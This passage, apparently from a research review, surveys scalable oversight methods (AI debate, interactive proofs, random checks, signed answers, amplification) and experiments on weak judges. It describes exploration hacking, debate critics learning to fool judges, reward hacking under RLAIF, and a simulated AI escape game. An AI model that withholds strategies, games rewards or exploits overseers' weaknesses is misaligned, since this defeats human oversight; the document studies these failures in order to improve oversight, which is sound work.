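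The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and one in 1,000 is bad, we should expect two bad actions, and the developers then have to show that sabotaging the research would take many more. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible. But an average of one in 1,000 is also consistent with 999 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. The resets and continued training are partly meant to stop the agent from concentrating its errors in one run.

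The first claim may be the hardest to support. Proofs that good play is honest don't help if training never finds good play. The usual sign that it has is that scores stop improving, but this can be misleading. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn about it. Opposition offers little protection if one model plays both sides, since the opponent may have the same reason to withhold the argument.

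One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, Alice was probably not holding back, though this assumes Bob is trying to win. They say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

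## Whether oversight can work without an opponent

Debate protects a judge only if the opponent is able and willing to expose a false claim. A weak checker can sometimes manage without an opponent. In 1990 Adi Shamir completed a proof, begun by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, that a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can settle. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

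With this method, a true claim always survives the checker's questions and a false one almost never does, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The checker's only advantage is that it chooses its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

### How random questions expose a lie

Take the statement "x or y", where x and y can each be true (1) or false (0). Three of the four combinations make it true. Suppose the prover claims that all four do.

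The checker first turns the statement into algebra. The formula $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false, so the prover is claiming that the four values of $g$ add up to 4. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97, a prime number, which leaves only 97 possible values.

1. The checker asks for $g(x,0) + g(x,1)$ as a formula in $x$. The true formula is $x + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it sends $2x + 1$.
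2. The checker picks a random number for $x$, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, so the prover now has to defend the claim that $g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 21$. The true sum is 11.
3. The checker asks for $g(10,y)$ as a formula in $y$. The true formula is $10 - 9y$. The prover sends $10 + y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21.
4. The checker picks a random number for $y$, say 5. The prover's formula gives 15. The checker works out $g(10,5) = 10 + 5 - 50 = -35$, which is the same as 62 in this arithmetic. The two don't match, so the claim is false.

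Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the 97 numbers the checker might pick. The prover gets two such chances, so it escapes detection at most about 2 percent of the time. With a 20-digit prime instead of 97, the chance is negligible. A statement with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations, but the checker needs only 100 rounds. Shamir extended the method from counting to the alternating "there is" and "for all" statements that define PSPACE.

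In the debate about prime numbers, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the lie. Here a random question will probably expose the lie even if nobody knows where it is, because the algebra spreads a lie about a few values across almost all the others.

### Why human judgment breaks the method

In the last step, the checker computed $g$ for $x = 10$ and $y = 5$, although $x$ and $y$ are supposed to be true or false. That was possible because the checker had the formula.

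Now suppose $g$ is a reviewer's verdict on a medical study, where $x$ records whether the study assigned patients at random and $y$ records whether the doctors knew who got the drug. The reviewer can give a verdict on all four kinds of study, but nobody can say what the reviewer would think of a study with $x = 10$. The same is true of a laboratory experiment, because both are oracles, which return answers but have no formula to inspect. Debate avoids this problem because the debaters only ask the judge ordinary questions.

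A better proof can't fully fix this. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that short single-prover checks can't cover every computation that uses an oracle. As Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, one wrong answer can change the result while every other step stays valid. Suppose a computation uses an expert's answers to a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover who changes one answer reverses the result, and a checker who repeats 1,000 of the questions at random will find the change only 0.1 percent of the time. An honest opponent could point to the altered answer.

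Researchers disagree about how much debate assumes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that it requires two equally capable models, proper incentives and at least one truthful debater. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that an honest debater gives the judge a powerful AI ally, although oversight matters most when we can't trust any AI. These objections are slightly unfair to the original proposal, which relied on zero-sum rewards to make honesty the winning strategy, but the proposal still assumes that the rewards have this effect.

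### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi drop the opponent by restricting the computation to those that are $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers can't change the result. Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't alter any entry later.
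2. The prover shows that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. This step takes the answers as given, so it involves no human judgment and standard methods work.
3. The checker picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The checker puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers must be wrong. If $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and the checker repeats 100 questions, the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most 13 percent. With 700 questions, it falls below one in a million. These numbers are the same whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million.

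Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a handful of their answers has little value. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

Asking many people the same question protects against careless mistakes, but one of their own examples shows that it doesn't make a rare flaw easier to find. They imagine checking a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose there are 1,000 passages and one is bad. If one person judges each passage, a single false answer can hide the bad one, so the verdict isn't robust. If 101 people judge each passage and the majority decides, it takes 51 false answers to hide it, but that is still only about 0.05 percent of the 101,000 answers. To have a good chance of catching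 one, the checker would have to repeat about 4,000 questions, while asking one person about each passage takes only 1,000.

People are also less consistent than an oracle, which always answers the same question in the same way. If people would repeat their own answer 99 percent of the time, an honest prover would pass all 100 of 100 checks only 37 percent of the time. The checker could tolerate a few mismatches, but would then need more checks. As in debate, even a perfect check establishes only what people would say, so the result will include any misconception they share.

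Newer forms of debate need something similar, a stable argument, but they fail more safely. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is unstable. By contrast, a single prover can get a false result accepted if the computation isn't robust, so developers who rely on random checks have to know in advance that the task is robust.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial. It brings back the algebraic check and needs only one query to the oracle. Unlike a person, a database can be converted into this form.

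In all these protocols, the checker knows what computation the prover should carry out and lacks only the time to do it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to perform, which are the ones that matter most for training beyond human ability. Goldwasser and Kalai partly address this by letting the prover supply its own argument, so the checker only needs a procedure for judging arguments, though that procedure must still be robust.

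### Restoring the prover from a saved copy

Developers can save an AI prover's exact state, ask it a question, then restore that state and ask a different question, and the prover will have no memory of the first. They can't do this with a human witness. Guan and colleagues use this technique in place of the cryptographic fingerprint. The prover works out its full list of answers, and the checker requests one entry at a time, restoring the prover after each. Since the prover has no record of which other entries the checker has seen, it can't adjust its answers to fit them. Cross-examination in debate uses saved copies for the same reason.

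The check then takes less computation and doesn't rely on cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding cryptography an advantage because AI is bringing more scrutiny to its usual assumptions. They point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. But the computation still has to be robust, and the prover must have no memory outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file or post on a website could leave itself a note. The method would therefore suit an agent in the offline data center of Buhl and colleagues' safety case better than one with internet access.

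The researchers tested the protocol with a judge from the 2018 debate experiment, a network that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The computation ran the judge on up to 67 million random six-pixel selections from one image and determined whether it guessed a given digit for most of them. The checker needed a median of about 76 questions and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, the checker took about an eighth as long as running everything directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

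So few questions were enough only because the votes were lopsided. For 76 random checks to be that reliable, about 30 percent of the answers would have to change to flip the majority. With that margin, a checker could have found the majority without any prover by polling a few hundred selections at random. The experiment shows that the protocol is practical to run, but not yet that it can check something people couldn't easily check for themselves.

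### Signed answers

If the oracle signs its answers, the checker doesn't have to repeat any of them. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) developed this idea in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* to protect privacy. In their example, an employer wants to confirm an AI system's conclusion that a worker is fit to work at heights, without seeing the worker's medical records. A physician answers the medical questions and attaches to each answer a digital signature, which only the physician can produce but anyone can check. The prover then gives a short proof that it holds signed answers to all the questions and that they support the conclusion.

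This works even when a single answer decides the result, so the computation doesn't have to be robust. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that without signatures no method can keep the records private for every such computation, and that adding a second debater doesn't help.

Goldwasser and Kalai use signatures to produce certificates that auditors and other systems can check without consulting the oracle again. They show that when the checking procedure is public and deterministic, robustness alone can't produce such certificates unless the checker repeats a large share of the questions or the public setup is very long. A prover who can predict which questions the checker will repeat can answer those correctly and falsify the rest.

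Signatures are realistic for laboratories and databases, but less so for large numbers of human judgments. In the robust protocol, a prover that predicts people's answers very accurately could fill in most of the answers itself, and people would only answer the random checks. With signatures, people would have to make and sign every judgment in a computation, even if there were a million, because the prover can't sign for them. A signature also shows only who gave an answer, not whether it was right.

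| Method | What it relies on | Questions the checker puts to the oracle | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a written-out argument | An honest opponent who can find the error | One, at the disputed step | A false claim can win |
| Random checks | A robust computation | Proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ | A false claim can pass |
| Random checks with restored copies | A robust computation and a prover with no outside memory | Proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ | A false claim can pass |
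| Signed answers | Honest, careful signers who answer every question | None | A false answer can pass |

### Helpers in place of opponents

These protocols check answers that a model has already produced. In 2018, two groups proposed giving the human supervisor AI helpers as a way to train a model on tasks people can't grade.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model can help with harder questions, so the person and the copies together are always slightly more capable than the model learning from them.

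One of the tasks uses a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. To find where an item ends up after 20 shuffles, the supervisor asks where it is after 10, then where an item in that position goes after 10 more. A model that can handle 10 shuffles can answer both questions, and training it on the final answer teaches it to handle 20 in one step.

Christiano and colleagues tested five tasks of this kind, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So a model can learn without anyone grading its final answers, at least when a program can split the problem perfectly. These tests can't show whether people can split up a research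 question in the same way.

The method assumes that a person with several copies does at least slightly better than one copy alone. Mistakes could offset that gain by accumulating from level to level. If each answer depends on two easier ones, the easiest are 99 percent accurate, and nothing corrects errors, accuracy after six levels is $0.99^{64}$, or about 53 percent.

Amplification therefore needs some way to catch mistakes. In a shortest-route task, the fixed program compared two suggestions for the next step and kept the one closer to the destination. It returned a question mark if a suggested step didn't exist. In a hypothetical comparison of two transit systems, helpers search each design for risks. They are criticizing the designs, but no helper gains from another's failure. Each subquestion goes to an independent copy, whereas a debater has to defend an answer to the whole question.

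Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In this method, models that have already been trained help the user grade a new model's work. To train a model to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user would first train simpler models to summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. The user would then grade the novel with their help, and a reward model would learn to imitate those grades. Once trained, the novel-writing model could help grade a more difficult task.

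The recursive scheme works only if evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and if the user remembers to evaluate every aspect that matters. The model may sacrifice anything the user leaves out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of aspects and another point out what is missing. They also compare the scheme to statements of the form $\exists x\, \forall y$, in which the main agent proposes $x$ and the helper replies with $y$. The comparison holds only if the helper acts as a critic and looks for the reply that most damages the proposal. But the helper is rewarded for being useful to the user, which it can be whether the proposal is good or bad. The paper reports no tests of the scheme and leaves open whether errors would accumulate.

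### Letting models agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues took cooperation further in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Two models that disagree about a question look for the source of the disagreement, which the researchers call the crux. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. The two stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then gives the final answer.

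The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right.

| Help given to the weaker judge | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

A simple calculation explains why a weak judge might do better this way. Suppose the models end up agreeing on the truth in a fraction $T$ of cases, agreeing on the wrong answer in a fraction $F$, and still disagreeing in the rest. A judge who accepts every agreement and otherwise guesses is right in a fraction

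$$T + \frac{1 - T - F}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T - F}{2}$$

of cases. In a debate where neither side can concede, the same judge is right half the time. Cooperation therefore helps whenever the models agree on the truth more often than on a falsehood.

The same calculation shows that the judge contributes little. The models reached agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. With accuracy at 62.1 percent, the models agreed on the wrong answer roughly a third of the time, and almost nothing stopped those errors. The better model in each pair answered 64.6 percent of these questions correctly before any discussion, so always trusting that model would have worked slightly better, although a real supervisor might not know which model was better. With stronger judges, the advantage disappeared and debate did better by about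 3 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer, and they don't use the method for training. Their work therefore doesn't cover the situation debate was designed for, where models that share a reward could earn it by agreeing on a falsehood.

### Critics weaker than the model they criticize

A critic doesn't have to be as capable as the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic only had to suggest a useful direction, such as a condition to check. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve 40 percent alone raised the strong model's score from 71.7 to 75.0 percent, a gain of two problems. With another pair of models, the score rose from 50.5 to 52.0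 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on following detailed instructions.

Some of this improvement may come from having a second attempt, because the researchers didn't test a strong model that revised its answer without a critique. They did test critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer wrong. With 16 attempts per question, the strong model followed the instructions at least once on 77.8 percent of prompts without critiques, 90.8 percent with ordinary critiques and 88.0 percent with the harmful ones. Most of the gain on this task therefore didn't depend on good advice. The quality of the advice did matter on the science questions, where the harmful critiques removed the whole gain.

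Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already seen the critique. Its average score on instructions rose from 61.6 percent to a peak of 68.7 percent. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent but fell back to 39.3 percent by the end of training. During training, the researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so the method still relied on absolute grades, which required knowing the right answers.

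### When an opponent is worth having

Oversight can work without an opponent in some settings, because robustness or signatures can take the opponent's place. But a lone prover and a short check aren't enough for every computation that depends on human judgment, so developers who remove the opponent have to rely on another assumption instead. Having an opponent doesn't guarantee that oversight works either, since debate still fails when the opponent can't find the flaw, has a reason to hide it, or can't make the judge understand it.

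Even in debate research, the opponent now argues less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that prover-estimator debate gives up the counterarguments of the original design, and lists restoring them as an open problem.

The most reasonable assumption depends on the task. Random checks suit a conclusion drawn from thousands of similar judgments, and signatures suit one drawn from laboratory measurements. Neither helps much with a long contract that has one bad clause, when people have to judge every clause and don't have time to read them all. They can check such a contract quickly only if someone finds the clause and points to it. A cooperative critic could do that as well as a rival could. The case for rivalry is that a critic trained alongside the writer might get more reward by agreeing with it, but none of these experiments trained a critic with that incentive.

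## What experiments show about debate with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only tested whether reading a debate helps a weaker judge pick the right answer. A few have also used the judge's verdicts as rewards, and these matter most here because the argument for competition is about training.

### Debates about a hidden text

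In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

Debate did better when the debaters could read the passage and the judge saw only the quotations they chose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used this design with human debaters and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With more skilled experts, the results of debate improved and those of consultancy got worse.

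In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern with language models as debaters, on questions with two possible answers.

| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These gains may have come mostly from the quotations, since a judge who can't see a story learns something from any extract. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is a weak baseline, because the judge is right only half the time if the consultant is equally persuasive on either side. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate had a clear advantage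 only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and little or no advantage on the other tasks.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be more persuasive brought no such gain.

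| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's argument | 68% |
| Each side's argument on its own, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both arguments together, written independently | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points, and letting the sides respond to each other added only two. The judge was just as accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no room for replies. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to provide most of the benefit.

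### When the judge can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate without hiding anything from the judge. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution. Both argued their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution alone. This comparison was fairer than ordinary consultancy because neither model had to defend an answer it had rejected.

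Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. For each type, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right, and $R$ is the share of solutions of that type that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 70 percent of the time. But that judge's F1 score is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so the macro-F1 is only 0.41.

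| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |

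Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing came partly from the judge's instructions, since it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This would be valuable in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that produced it.

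Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. One is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because that was true in every pairing, including the two where debate failed.

The other condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 78 to 100 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The judge gpt-oss-20B did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, so the critic's opinion seems to have replaced its own checking.

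The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because the experiment tested just five pairings. In every pairing, either both held or neither did, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, which could itself explain their success.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdict after reading only the opening arguments matched its verdict after reading the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. The judge's macro-F1 also came within 3 points of the critic's. The debate gave the judge little beyond the critic's opinion, so developers who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly.

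The critic in this experiment could agree with the proposer and received no reward for winning. The gains are therefore evidence that an independent check helps, but not that competition specifically does.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct beliefs that a judge already holds. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. Judges picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

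| What human judges experienced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements with debate are statistically significant. But guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a debate that only made people abandon their beliefs and guess would have raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50 percent, which is more than half of the improvement. Judging by the percentages, there were also only about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, so the final difference of 9 points between them could easily be due to chance.

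Judges who were more confident were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, 61 percent chose correctly, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore get a more accurate training signal by discarding uncertain verdicts, but would have fewer verdicts to train on.

The results for model judges depended on the model.

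| Model judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the answers, so debate had fewer errors to correct than it did with people. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to start from a true or false general belief, accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8 to 60.9 percent for GPT-4o, but barely changed for the other three large models. The paper's title therefore draws too sharp a contrast. Some models correct their judgments through debate, but developers can't assume that a particular judge will.

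In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that arguments designed to exploit common biases shifted human judges' verdicts towards whichever side used them.

### As the gap in ability grows

Debate can supervise models beyond human ability only if it keeps working as the judge falls further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They set up four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight, and gave each model one Elo rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general ability.

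In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct side. Judges with higher general ratings were better at this, but the debaters' general ratings made almost no difference. Engels and colleagues found this promising because more persuasive models didn't fool the judge more often. But more capable debaters also didn't help the judge more, although the theory of debate relies on strong debaters to extend what a weak judge can decide. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made judges more accurate when the judges couldn't see the text.

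Engels and colleagues then considered supervising a very strong model in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if the overseer has rating $G_j$ in stage $j$ and its opponent has rating $H_j$, the chance of success over $n$ stages is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}.$$

Adding stages makes each contest easier for the overseer but adds more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game. An opponent with 400 points more general ability cancels that advantage, so a single stage succeeds half the time. With one model midway between them, there are two stages. The overseer in each stage leads by 200 points and wins 76 percent of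 the time, so both stages succeed 58 percent of the time. With three stages, each overseer wins 82 percent of the time, but all three stages succeed only 56 percent of the time.

Using the ratings from their games, Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable chance of success when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
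|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberate flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

On this estimate, a judge 400 points below the debaters is barely more accurate than one who picks sides at random. Debate looks far better than the other games because random picks are right 50 percent of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

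The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. Each debate dataset contained only 20 questions, and the researchers prompted the models to play their roles instead of training them to win. The figures are better evidence that the judge's ability matters than of how often oversight would succeed at a particular gap.

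### Training a model against its critic

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported on training with a critic whose reward came from its opponent's failure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge. Each debate had four steps:

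1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If a share $r$ of the votes goes to Alice, Alice's reward is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$.

One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both Alice and Bob. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and could solve about 67 percent of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

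Kenton and colleagues compared debate with RLAIF in which the same judge graded Alice without hearing from Bob. In both methods, they used the known right answers only to measure progress. As an approximate upper limit, they also trained a model with RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), in which a program checked Alice's answer against the known one.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
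|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob (debate) | 74.7% |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on a judge's opinion and training on the truth:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

This difference is only about 2 percentage points, but a bigger one appeared after accuracy peaked. Under RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know to stop training then.

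Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance using the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the incorrect ones. Alice's average reward is 0.80, and the correlation is 0.58. Now suppose Alice learns a style of presentation that gets 74 correct and 22 incorrect solutions accepted. Her reward rises to 0.96 and the correlation drops to 0.24, but she has become no better at mathematics. In the experiment, this correlation fell steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

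The team also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, accuracy fell less with a critic than without one, and less still when Alice could answer the critique. Her answer nearly made up for the accuracy lost by weakening the judge. With the normal judge, letting her answer had no advantage in preliminary tests. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training, and with weaker judges, than Elasky and colleagues' tests suggest.

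In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since a model that learned to mislead people during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, the judge accepted them, and Bob won on almost every problem. The main experiments penalized critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Bob still used some arguments that relied on presentation more than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers limit the players somehow. A word limit can also prevent Bob from fully explaining a real mistake, because some explanations take more than 150 words.

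In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters little in itself. Only Alice's first answer is useful after training, so false accusations from Bob are acceptable as long as the pressure teaches Alice to write correct solutions. They concede that Bob's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence", since a limit that stops Bob from fooling the judge may also stop Bob from exposing a subtle flaw.

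A separate test suggests that the judge was the main obstacle. When the team trained Bob on known answers, Bob learned to accurately classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong. Progress was slow when they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. This difficulty in convincing the judge may be why debate stopped short of the accuracy that RLVR reached.

### Why a similar experiment had a worse outcome

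In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems using a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless criticism, and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

A generator can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject so many solutions that it accepts only 30 percent of correct ones and 10 percent of incorrect ones. If 80 percent of solutions are correct, the judge is right only 42 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. But a correct solution still receives three times the average reward of an incorrect one, so the generator can keep learning unless the critic persuades the judge to reject everything.

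Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to task difficulty. Before training, Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

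Easy problems also give the critic less reason to look for real mistakes. If the generator is right 95 percent of the time, only 1 solution in 20 contains a mistake, and the critic can win on the others only by misleading the judge. If the generator is right 70 percent of the time, 6 in 20 contain mistakes, so looking for them helps the critic win more often. A critic with little room for private reasoning may also find it easier to sound convincing than to locate an error. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Bob could reason privately at any length but could say only a little.

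The two studies' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the Google DeepMind experiment too, Bob overwhelmed the judge when there was no word limit, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They point out that the critic has a built-in advantage, since Bob can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive whatever Bob says. Whether debate training works thus seems to depend on details of the game that nobody yet knows how to set in advance.

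### What rivalry adds to one good critique

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether training the critic to win helps, using a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair of solution and critique.

They imitated training by best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If a pool contains $N$ solutions and $k$ is a solution's rank, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the chance of keeping it is

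$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

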